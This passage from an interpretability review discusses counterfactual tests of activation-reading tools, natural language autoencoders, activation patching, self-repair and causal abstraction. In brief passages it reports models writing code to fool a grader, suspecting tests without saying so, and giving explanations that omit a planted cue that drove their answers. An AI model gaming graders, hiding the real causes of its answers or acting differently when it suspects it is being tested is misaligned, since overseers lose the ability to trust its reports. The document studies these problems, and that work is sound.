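3. *Investigate.* The investigator runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how much the rate of the behaviour changes.
4. *Verify.* A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation.

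In one investigation, a prompt asked Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, citing the show's fame in its written reasoning. But when the investigator moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as the truth, because many of the investigator's explanations are probably wrong in part. They turn these effects into yes/no claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and leave out claims in between. The false claims aren't easy to dismiss, because they are hypotheses that the investigator thought worth testing.

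The main experiment asked whether tools that read activations help a predictor judge these claims. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and gave a probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- An *activation oracle* is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations.
- A *natural language autoencoder* describes an activation in a few short passages of English.
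- A sparse autoencoder lists the features active at a given word, each with a short label.

The predictor could not edit the prompt or the activations, because then it could simply have run the experiment. The score is AUROC, the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim above a random false one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These are the scores on 1,294 claims about Gemma, including runs with two other predictors:

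| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool beat reading the conversation, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result held for a second target model, for a model that reasons in writing before it answers, and for all 4,433 claims before filtering. Giving Opus more tool calls or more descriptions made no difference, and neither did a night of automated attempts to find better instructions. All four researchers had helped develop at least one of the tools, so they had no obvious reason to look for a negative result.

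### Why the tools did not help

The tools did change the predictor's predictions. In one case, Gemma recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM can't generate text. The claim was that Gemma would change its recommendation if the prompt added that the chatbot must reply in natural language. The autoencoder's descriptions didn't mention the difference between models that can generate text and models that can't. From this, the predictor correctly inferred that the added requirement would have no effect.

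In another case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on the video site Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one. The predictor concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter, but changing it eliminated the behaviour.

Gains of the first kind and losses of the second roughly cancelled out. The descriptions usually covered both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never the causal link between them. Among 479 true claims, the predictor received an explicit statement of the link for only three (0.6 per cent). Vaguer clues appeared for 47 per cent of true claims and 30 per cent of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could already infer from the conversation. When the description gave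 no link, the predictor tended to predict that the edit wouldn't matter. For the natural language autoencoder, this cut accuracy on true claims from 73 to 63 per cent and raised it on false claims from 74 to 81 per cent.

The same tools had done well in auditing games, in which researchers train a model to have a secret and an investigator tries to discover it. In those games, the secret shows up in the activations as a concept that is not in the prompt. In an ordinary conversation, the cause is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is telling which part it is.

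Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found something similar when they tested whether the descriptions reveal why Qwen3-8B got a question wrong. In some cases a misleading mark beside one of the options had caused the error, and in others Qwen would have made the same error without it. The descriptions became better at separating the two cases early in the autoencoder's training, then stopped improving. Feeding the autoencoder activations from more layers and positions improved other scores but not this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what the model would have done otherwise. Karvonen and colleagues also consider the more hopeful possibility that the information is there but current tools fail to extract it, and neither experiment shows which explanation is right.

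CHIVE measures what information the tools' descriptions add beyond the conversation, so an accurate description of something already visible there scores zero. Its results therefore don't show that the descriptions are false. The highest possible score is also unknown, because some effects may be unpredictable without running the edit.

Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes on its tests of new models. In a blog post accompanying their paper, Karvonen and colleagues (2026) note that most of the behaviours in CHIVE are simple, such as coding mistakes, and that the tools may work better on the more complex behaviours that can come up in system cards, such as writing code to fool a grader. They add that the claims in system cards tend to be about what a model believed, not about what would have changed its behaviour.

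Many claims about what a model believed imply a prediction about what it would have done if it had believed something else. For example, learning that a model thought it was allowed to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if it would otherwise have respected the restriction. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only "suggestive evidence". They also point out that most such case studies don't show what a reader could have learned from the conversation alone. Adding that comparison seems modest and useful.

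### Training models to predict their own behaviour

The CHIVE claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own conversation, asked whether a given edit would change its behaviour, and trained it to answer yes or no correctly. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5-397B, which acted as its own investigator.

Both models improved on new investigations, including ones built from a different source of conversations, and came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8 reading the same material. They also got better at predicting whether removing someone's stated opinion or another planted hint from the prompt would change their answer, although the training data contained no questions of this kind. Before training, the smaller model answered yes to nearly all of these questions. Afterwards, when the hint was the user's own opinion about a moral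 dispute, it answered yes in 82 per cent of the cases where the hint had mattered and 9 per cent of those where it hadn't. It was much worse with hints in exam questions, where it gave a false yes 53 per cent of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on identical data about Qwen, then did the same with data about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target itself did. So the training may have taught the models general facts about how the target behaves, which any model could learn, rather than how to inspect their own internal workings.

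Mayne and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion using a different test. They replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer. The original explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which they take as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. However, each substitute explanation was another model's account of its own answer, and that model may have had different reasons for it. The advantage therefore shows that a model's explanation contains something specific to that model, but not that the model can observe its own workings. The comparison with a second model trained on the same data seems a better test of that, although Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that an advantage might appear with more training.

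### Descriptions that identify an activation without explaining it

Natural language autoencoders are trained to reconstruct activations from text, which is quite different from prediction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) builds them from two copies of the model under study. The *verbaliser* turns an activation $h$ into a piece of text $z$, and the *reconstructor* uses only that text to produce an estimate $\hat{h}$ of the activation. Training minimises the squared distance $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2$. From the resulting descriptions, the reconstructor recovers about 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in activations.

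Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description isn't necessarily true just because the activation can be reconstructed well from it. A description might say that the activation responds to words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first claim. If someone changed the second claim to say that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the reconstruction score would change only as far as the new words changed the reconstructed activation. A false description with the right vocabulary could therefore score as well as a true one. In their terms, the first claim *identifies* the activation and the second *characterises* it, and characterisation improves the score only where it helps with identification.

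Some evidence supports this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted individual claims from descriptions and found that removing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the text hurt more than removing an unrelated false claim, which suggests that related claims help reconstruction even when they are false. The rate of false claims also stayed roughly constant during training. *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, another 2026 paper, describes reconstruction that depends on the wording of a false claim. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, also from 2026, reviews other researchers' experiments and finds that they support the same conclusion.

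The best evidence on the other side comes from editing the descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". The autoencoder's description suggested that Claude was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They rewrote the description to be about a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to Claude's activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. In another experiment, the prompt implied that Claude would earn a reward for even numbers, although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description made Claude give odd numbers more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captures what Claude believes about the reward.

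Šekrst and Geld reply that these experiments show that the activation influences the answer, but not that it is a belief. The edit would have the same effect if the activation were a representation of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs. They also note that the evidence comes from checking Claude's behaviour, not from the reconstruction score. Their argument about the score seems right, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede much of it. They acknowledge that the training objective doesn't force the text to have any connection with the activation's meaning, and they recommend using the descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means.

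Researchers still disagree about how often such a test is possible. The autoencoders can be used to detect whether a model suspects, without saying so, that it is being tested. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote test prompts to be more realistic. As they had predicted, signs of suspicion in the descriptions became less common or stayed the same. Šekrst and Geld object that the result would be the same if the activation merely registered that a prompt looked artificial.

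They propose checking a sample of characterisations against the model's behaviour and giving each one credit in proportion to the counterfactual predictions it gets right. Researchers would mark the rest as hypotheses. Bazzani and Mossing tried a different remedy, rewarding the verbaliser for accurate claims during a short final stage of training. Its claims about the text became more accurate, but its claims about the model's inner state, which are the ones Šekrst and Geld worry about, earned no reward or penalty because the judge could not check them.

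Coming up with hypotheses may also be easier than choosing between them. Karvonen and colleagues took four behaviours that natural language autoencoders had helped to explain and described them to two older Claude models without mentioning the causes. For every behaviour, the right cause was among the model's first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts, though the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have made guessing easier. If good guesses are that easy to come by, an explanation is most valuable when it helps to choose between them, and CHIVE tests whether explanations do this.

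### Edits, predictors and internal routes

An edit often changes more than one thing. Renaming "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" changes two names, so the drop in errors doesn't show which name was responsible. Replacing only "max" cut Gemma's error rate from 87 to about 17 per cent, and replacing only "min" cut it to about 7 per cent, so Gemma reliably makes the error only when both names are present. Karvonen and colleagues removed from their evaluation the roughly 10 per cent of claims in which an edit had changed several things at once.

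Mayne and colleagues, by contrast, argue that changing one feature at a time misses how features combine, so their questions could differ in two features. Both positions are reasonable. Single changes are better for finding a cause, while combined changes are a harder test of whether an explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole. Scores from the two kinds of test therefore aren't comparable.

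A simulatability score also depends on who makes the predictions and what they know. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a model outputs the explanation that omnivores can use chopsticks, then answers that pigs cannot. The explanation may still be accurate, because the model may not encode the fact that pigs are omnivores.

The same explanation can have a positive or a negative gain, depending on the predictor. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to write full explanations of their behaviour, and these explanations improved the predictions of weak models but misled strong ones. The strong models already predicted well from the conversation, and the explanations contained confidently stated details that were often wrong.

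An explanation can perfectly predict how a model's output changes with its input without identifying the computation that produces the output. Karvonen and colleagues use "explanation" to mean a claim about behaviour, not about the model's internal computation. Gemma's written answers follow each step of randomNum correctly and then misstate the range. The parameter names might prevent Gemma from working out the range, or Gemma might work it out correctly and then override it with a habitual association between "max" and an upper limit. Renaming the parameters would remove the error in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher would have to keep the prompt the same and change Gemma's activations.

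## The causal standard for components: changing activity inside the network

To find out whether Gemma computes the correct range for randomNum before giving the wrong one, a researcher might first look for the correct range in Gemma's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict a variable from a network's activations. If a probe could predict "2 to 11", the researcher would know that the information was present, but not whether Gemma used it.

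A probe can succeed on information that the network doesn't use, because networks retain a lot of detail from their inputs. For example, when a network computes XOR by the one-alone algorithm, a probe can tell perfectly from the two inputs whether at least one of them is 1, by checking whether $a + b$ is greater than a half. But the algorithm doesn't use "a OR b". Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite similar findings for language models, which encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. A probe's accuracy doesn't necessarily track how much the model's behaviour depends on that information.

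Defenders of the causal standard therefore ask researchers to change the information inside the network and check whether the computation that supposedly depends on it changes as predicted. If Gemma relies on an internal estimate of the range, overwriting the estimate should change its answer. Probes remain useful for deciding where to intervene.

### Activation patching in both directions

Activation patching is the standard way to intervene. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts interpretability techniques for non-experts, illustrates it with two prompts about landmarks:

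1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and record its activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Do the same with a slightly different prompt, "The Colosseum is in", which gives "Rome". Researchers call this the corrupted prompt, although nothing needs to be wrong with it.
3. Run one of the prompts again, but overwrite the activation at a chosen layer and word with its value from the other run. Everything after that point recomputes.
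4. Measure how far the output has moved, for example by the logit difference between "Paris" and "Rome".

Step 3 can go in either direction. Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, or *denoising*, tests whether that activation can bring "Paris" back. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, or *noising*, tests whether "Paris" depends on it. Let $Y(p, q)$ be the measured output when the model runs on prompt $p$ but the component has its activation from prompt $q$. Then

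$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{clean}) - Y(\text{corrupted}, \text{corrupted}),$$

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(\text{clean}, \text{clean}) - Y(\text{clean}, \text{corrupted}).$$

These can differ a great deal. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) explains why with a component C that reads two others, A and B. Suppose that A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one:

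| What C computes | Denoising A | Noising A |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | No effect, because B is still 0 | C falls to 0 |
| A OR B | C rises to 1 | No effect, because B is still 1 |

Noising finds components that only work together, and denoising finds components that can each restore the output alone. *PatchLens* states that if denoising leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information was somewhere else. This doesn't follow in the AND case, where the output needs both components, so denoising just one can leave it unchanged even if that component carries relevant information.

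In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) measured both effects for every attention head in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. They call the noising effect minus the denoising effect the *interaction*, because it reflects how much a component's effect depends on the rest of the network's activity. The interaction is +1 for the AND gate above and −1 for the OR gate. One of the name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, ranked first of all heads by denoising effect (2.58 on the logit difference) but twelfth by noising effect (0.29).

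Nine heads that help detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 under noising, but only one did under denoising. The corrupted prompts mentioned three different names, so the corrupted run contained no repetition for these heads to detect.

The disagreement depends on the prompts as well as the network. When clean and corrupted prompts differed by a single word, as in a subject-verb agreement task, the two rankings correlated at 0.996. With the three-name prompts, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. A list of a model's most important components is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the direction of patching and the prompts used.

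### Sufficiency, necessity, completeness and independence

Researchers can also patch a whole circuit at once, or everything outside it. With two directions, this makes four tests:

| Property | What the researcher copies | The circuit passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The circuit's clean activations into the corrupted run | The clean behaviour returns |
| Necessity | The circuit's corrupted activations into the clean run | The clean behaviour disappears |
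| Completeness | All other clean activations into the corrupted run | The clean behaviour does not return |
| Independence | All other corrupted activations into the clean run | The clean behaviour survives |

These definitions come from *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a post in the blog series "Which Circuit is it?" by a writer who uses the name unruly abstractions. (Arora, Wu and colleagues used "completeness" for a score that comes from ablating the circuit, which is closer to necessity here.)

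In the table, sufficiency and independence both combine a clean circuit with a corrupted remainder, but they differ in which part the researcher overwrites and which part recomputes. For example, a component E might pass a 1 to component N on the clean prompt and a 0 on the corrupted prompt, and N passes the value on to the output. If the proposed circuit is N alone, setting N to 1 in the corrupted run restores the behaviour and setting it to 0 in the clean run destroys it, so N is sufficient and necessary. But setting E to 1 in the corrupted run also restores the behaviour, because N recomputes from E. The circuit is therefore incomplete, and for the same reason it isn't independent, but the sufficiency and necessity tests don't detect that E is missing.

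The series applies these tests to a small network with two leading candidate circuits, numbered 34 and 44. Both matched the network's outputs equally well, even on noisy and unusual inputs. *Poking and Editing the Circuits* then intervened on single nodes that each circuit shares with the full network. With ordinary activation values, circuit 34 predicted the resulting changes slightly better. With extreme values, most circuits passed, probably because the network's neurons level off at extreme inputs. Ordinary changes to nodes outside the circuits had little effect, but extreme ones changed the network's behaviour in ways that neither candidate predicted.

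The four tests then gave a much clearer result. Several circuits had perfect scores for sufficiency and necessity, but only circuit 34 had the highest score for both completeness and independence. The candidates were separated by the effect of the components they left out. One toy network can't show that this happens often, but the chain above suggests that it will happen whenever a proposed circuit starts too late in the computation.

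### Self-repair

Ablating all three name movers in GPT-2 small changes the logit difference, originally 2.57, by only 0.28 because of the backup heads that Wang and colleagues found. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives these figures as an example of self-repair, in which later components compensate for an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) had earlier found that ablating one attention layer made another compensate, and called this *The Hydra Effect*.

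Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads on ordinary text. A head's direct effect is the amount its own output adds to the logit of the correct next word, not counting anything later components do in response. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Self-repair has been found in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied enormously from word to word. Sometimes it more than made up for the loss, and the model did better without the head.

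Some self-repair has little to do with backups. Before a language model produces its logits, LayerNorm divides the sum of all the components' outputs by a measure of the sum's size. Ablating a head usually makes this measure smaller, so dividing by it amplifies what is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair. Another part comes from neurons that normally counteract the ablated head. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both contributions and the logit falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had found two attention heads in GPT-2 small that counteract other heads in this way, and they account for 39 per cent of the self-repair that follows the ablation of the name movers.

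Rushing and Nanda thought that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it does: the opposition is always there, and ablation releases it. They studied four models that had to judge statements true or false, and changed the one or two neurons that carried much of the verdict by a controlled amount $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 1$ these neurons have their normal activation, and at $\lambda = -1$ they have the activation from a matching statement with the opposite truth value. The contribution of a later unit $r$ to the verdict followed a straight line,

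$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\text{own}_r$ is a constant and $\gamma_r$ shows how the unit responds to the earlier signal. A negative $\gamma_r$ means that the unit works against the signal. Of 81 units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the results at values in between. Setting an activation to zero or to an average lands at a different $\lambda$ for each pair of statements, which could be one reason why self-repair looks so noisy.

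The evidence comes mostly from one true/false task, but the law can also account for components that look like dormant backups. A unit with $\text{own}_r = 0.3$ and $\gamma_r = -0.3$ contributes nothing in the normal model, where $\lambda = 1$, and 0.3 when the earlier signal is neutral, where $\lambda = 0$. This change comes from $\lambda$ alone, without a backup mechanism switching on. Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads they could test in the indirect object identification circuit followed the law, all with negative slopes.

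Ablating components one at a time can miss a backup. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can get the same score as an irrelevant component on any measure of that component in the intact model. Their method ablates each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing a chosen set of components, and ranks candidates by how much the effect grows. When the name movers were removed, it identified the eight documented backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, against 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other trios of heads that hurt task performance by a similar amount, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the backups don't simply respond to any damage.

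The documented list of backup heads may need revision. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that one of the eight heads hurts performance in the intact model (−0.36) but helps after the name movers are ablated (+0.24). Another has little effect before the ablation (0.05) and more after it (0.31). Three of the eight contribute about the same either way, so "backup" seems the wrong word for them.

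Not every circuit has a strong backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the circuit it had found for distinguishing living things and repeated the search. It found no compact replacement in any of four models, although many components could still each do a small part of the task.

Rushing and Nanda point out that people who want to find a circuit only need to know whether a component matters, not exactly how much. Since a few components matter far more than the rest, incomplete self-repair should rarely change which ones are identified, except in borderline cases. Self-repair matters more to someone who wants to disable a behaviour by removing the components responsible for it. For them, the important number is the logit difference that remains after ablation, however large a head's direct effect was.

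### Relevance and role

Hu and colleagues distinguish a component's causal relevance from its causal role. A component is relevant to a behaviour if changing it changes the behaviour. Its role is the operation it performs, and the same intervention effect can be compatible with several roles. In their example from neuroscience, silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song immediately, but permanently destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. Sudden silencing also disrupts downstream circuits, so someone who saw only the effect of silencing would overestimate the region's contribution to singing.

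In a similar case, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues ablated every attention head in GPT-2 outside the indirect object identification circuit. This lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit had already been ablated. The heads are relevant in both cases, but they help the model find the right name only when the circuit is intact.

To test a component's proposed role, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation and working out from it where and when an effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same. For example, if a head marks the repeated name so that later heads do not attend to it, patching that head should change how much the later heads attend to that name but hardly change their attention to "store". A change in the final answer would be consistent with this role, but also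 with many others.

Combining interventions can reveal how components depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice preparing to move. When the experimenters briefly silenced one side of a brain region that plans movements, that side's activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity didn't recover in time. Each side can evidently maintain the plan and restore the other, which the experimenters could not have learned by silencing only one side.

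A role also has to hold up when other components change. Suppose that patching head B moves the logit difference by 0.5. A circuit explanation usually treats that 0.5 as a fact about B, and it may stop being true once an earlier head A has changed. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one head at a time generally can't settle this. When the researcher patches A, B recomputes, and when they patch B, A keeps its normal value. They never see what replacing B does after A has changed. Kadu and colleagues add the missing runs and compare the two effects:

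$$\big[Y(A', B') - Y(A', B)\big] - \big[Y(A, B') - Y(A, B)\big],$$

where a prime marks a replaced output. The result is zero if replacing B has the same effect whether or not A has changed.

Kadu and colleagues applied this test to a name mover and to one of the earlier heads that send it information about which name to avoid. Changing the earlier head altered the name mover's effect by only 2.62 per cent of its typical size in the median run, and a preregistered replication on 24 new prompts also found small changes. The usual assumption therefore seems to hold for this pair, though they call the result exploratory because a comparison with control heads was inconclusive. The test fixes the name mover's output, so it doesn't show whether the name mover would still produce that output after the earlier head had changed.

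### A planted cue

When a language model explains its answer, the explanation might draw on whatever produced the answer, or the model might make up a plausible story from the answer alone. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) tested this by planting a cause in the prompt. Each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions included the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always wrong. Compared with the same questions without the cue, this raised the rate of answering X by 64 to 68 percentage points in three models and by about 30 points in a fourth, Llama-3.2-1B.

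The models almost never mentioned the expert when asked why they had chosen X. In three of the four models, at most 1.8 per cent of explanations attributed the answer to the cue, and in Qwen3-8B 6.4 per cent did. The cue may play no part in producing the explanation, or it may play a part that the model doesn't mention. Reading more explanations wouldn't distinguish these possibilities, so Eftekharizadeh looked for the cue's influence inside the models.

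Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence that a model uses some variable. *Attribution* shows that a few components account for most of an effect. *Transport* shows that activations copied from one run to another change the output. *Recoverability* shows that the variable can be read from the activations. Eftekharizadeh argues that each test can give a positive result for reasons unrelated to the variable. A component may matter for producing any fluent text, copying in any activation from another run may change the output, and the model may store information that it never uses. Each result therefore needs a control that keeps as much of the procedure as possible but removes the identity of the variable, here the option that the cue names.

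For attribution, the control was a random set of components of the same type from the same layers. In one sample of questions, the top components had 2.42 times as much effect on the explanation as the random set. The ratio was 1.85 in an independent sample, below the required 2. The overall effect was also too small compared with its variation to support a conclusion.

Transport failed more clearly. Copying activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation changed the explanation's next-word probabilities by 0.194 on the study's scale, compared with 0.189 when the activations came from a run in which the expert had recommended a different option. Nearly all of the effect came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of which option the cue had named. A cue naming an option that didn't exist produced an effect about ten times larger.

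The recoverability test was the most elaborate. Eftekharizadeh fitted directions in activation space that distinguish one cued option from another, and these predicted the differences on new questions with an $R^2$ of about 0.94 to 0.97, where 1 is perfect. The next step was to intervene along each direction $v$, either erasing that part of the activation $h$,

$$h \leftarrow h - \langle h, v\rangle v,$$

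or swapping in the value it has when the cue names another option. There were two controls. One was a random direction with the same statistical spread as real activations. The other came from the same fitting procedure after scrambling the labels that said which option each cue had named.

The effects below are percentages of the change that results from actually editing the cue in the prompt:

| Model | Cue's effect on answers (points) | Effect of the intervention | Result |
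|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | None detectable | No effect for the controls to explain |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 0.01% (swap) | Negligible, and failed the controls |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.28% (erasure) | Beat the random direction but not the scrambled one |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | 0.05% (swap) | Passed, with unequal edits |

In Llama-3.2-3B, the fitted direction beat the random one in all three repetitions but failed the scrambled-label control. The direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the effect, when the rule fixed in advance required it to be clearly below 50. The two edits were about the same size, so a larger edit in the control doesn't explain the failure.

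This control may be stricter than it looks, because the scrambled direction still combines real differences between runs with different cues, and erasing it could remove some genuine information about the cue. If so, the large effect of erasing it would count against the claim that the fitted direction is specific to a pair of options, but not against the claim that the model uses the cue. Eftekharizadeh also acknowledges that scrambling changes which pairs of options the fitting procedure compares, and calls the comparison a stress test.

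Llama-3.2-1B met the criterion when Eftekharizadeh swapped values along the direction. The effect was larger than that of either control in every repetition. However, the edits along the true direction were about three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, and larger edits tend to have larger effects. Eftekharizadeh reports this but leaves the criterion unchanged. Erasing the direction had also seemed to work in this model on a preliminary set of questions, but the effect disappeared on the final set.

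Even a clean pass would have been ambiguous. The model always had to explain answer X, so changing the cue from X to another option also changed whether the expert agreed with that answer. An effect could have come from the disagreement rather than from the option named. An intervention can also act through pathways that the model does not normally use.

The two Llama models also show that how easily a cue can be read from activations is a poor guide to how much it affects answers. The cue changed answers less than half as often in the 1B model as in the 3B model, yet it was almost equally easy to read from their activations, with an $R^2$ of 0.94 and 0.96.

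Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failed controls only that use of the cue is "not established" along the routes tested. The interventions in the recoverability test changed one direction at one position in one layer. They could miss the cue if the model spreads it over several positions or carries it in a form that no single direction captures. The choice of layer makes a miss more likely. Eftekharizadeh picked the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, to avoid searching for one where the intervention happened to work. That was layer 3 in Qwen3-1.7B and layer 2 in Llama-3.2-3B, close to where the prompt's words enter the network, and the explanation may depend on the cue in a much later layer.

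## The causal standard for whole algorithms: interchange interventions, causal abstraction and causal scrubbing

Patching one component shows whether it matters to a behaviour, but a mechanistic explanation describes a whole algorithm. Geiger and colleagues hold that such an explanation is faithful when corresponding interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects.

### Swapping a carry

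The school method for adding two-digit numbers has an intermediate step that a researcher can swap. It adds the ones digits $u_1$ and $u_2$, carries a one if they make ten or more, and then adds the tens digits $t_1$ and $t_2$ together with the carry $c$:

$$c = \mathbf{1}[u_1 + u_2 \geq 10], \qquad \text{tens} = t_1 + t_2 + c, \qquad \text{ones} = (u_1 + u_2) \bmod 10.$$

Suppose someone proposes that a language model adds in this way and holds $c$ in a particular activation $h$. An interchange intervention tests the proposal in four steps:

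1. Run the model on a *base* input, 27 + 64. The ones digits make 11, so $c$ is 1 and the answer is 91.
2. Run it on a *source* input, 18 + 11, and record $h$. The ones digits make 9, so $c$ is 0.
3. Run the base input again, with $h$ overwritten by the recorded value.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. The digits of 27 + 64 stay as they were, but $c$ is now 0, so the tens digit is 2 + 6 + 0 = 8 and the answer is 81.

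The explanation passes if the model also outputs 81, which is a demanding prediction because 81 is the answer to neither sum. An output of 29 would suggest that $h$ contains the whole source answer, and an output of 91 would suggest that the model doesn't get its carry from $h$.

Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. For $N$ pairs of a base $b_i$ and a source $s_i$,

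$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[M_{h \leftarrow h(s_i)}(b_i) = E_{c \leftarrow c(s_i)}(b_i)\big].$$

A false explanation can have a fairly high IIA. Suppose a network computes XOR by the not-both algorithm, and someone claims that its "a OR b" neuron holds the first step of one-alone. The two algorithms give the same output after ten of the sixteen possible swaps, so this claim has an IIA of 62.5 per cent. In the addition task, if the base and the source have the same carry, the prediction is the usual answer, and a network that ignores $h$ will pass. *MIB* therefore combines random pairs with pairs such as 17 + 75 and 11 + 71, where the swap has to turn 92 into 82.

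Researchers also need to swap several variables at once, because single swaps can miss a false explanation. For example, a network might have five identical components that each check whether a number is between 5 and 10, and answer yes if at least three of them output yes. A false explanation of this network is an algorithm in which two components check only "at least 5", two check only "at most 10", one checks both, and the answer is yes if at least four output yes. Swapping any single component never changes the answer of either the network or the algorithm, so the explanation gets a perfect score on single swaps. But if the base input is 1 and the source input is 7, swapping both of the supposed "at least 5" components changes the algorithm's answer to yes, while the network still answers no.

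### Causal abstraction

IIA is meant to measure causal abstraction, a relation between the network and the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues treat both as causal models, each a set of variables with a rule that determines each variable's value from the others. The network has far more variables than the algorithm. A *constructive* abstraction assigns each variable $X$ of the algorithm its own set of network variables, $\Pi_X$, and a function $\pi_X$ that translates their values into a value of $X$. Some network variables may belong to no set.

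Write $\tau$ for all these translations together, $M_i$ for the values of all the network's variables after an intervention $i$, and $E_{\omega(i)}$ for the values of all the algorithm's variables after the matching intervention. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention that has a match,

$$\tau(M_i) = E_{\omega(i)}.$$

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues show that every constructive abstraction simplifies the network by dropping variables, merging several variables into one, and merging several values of a variable into one. For example, one might get from a network to a carry by dropping most of the neurons, combining three of the rest, and treating every total above some threshold as a 1.

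This framework also covers the simpler tests. Geiger and colleagues describe a behavioural evaluation as abstraction by an algorithm with only two variables, the input and the output. Such an algorithm has no intermediate step to intervene on, so it describes nothing inside the network. The causal standard is therefore stricter for explanations that specify more steps.

Exact abstraction is too much to expect of a large network. In an *approximate* abstraction, researchers choose a distance $d$ between two outcomes and a set of interventions, and average the error:

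$$\text{error} = \operatorname*{average}_i \; d\big(\tau(M_i),\, E_{\omega(i)}\big).$$

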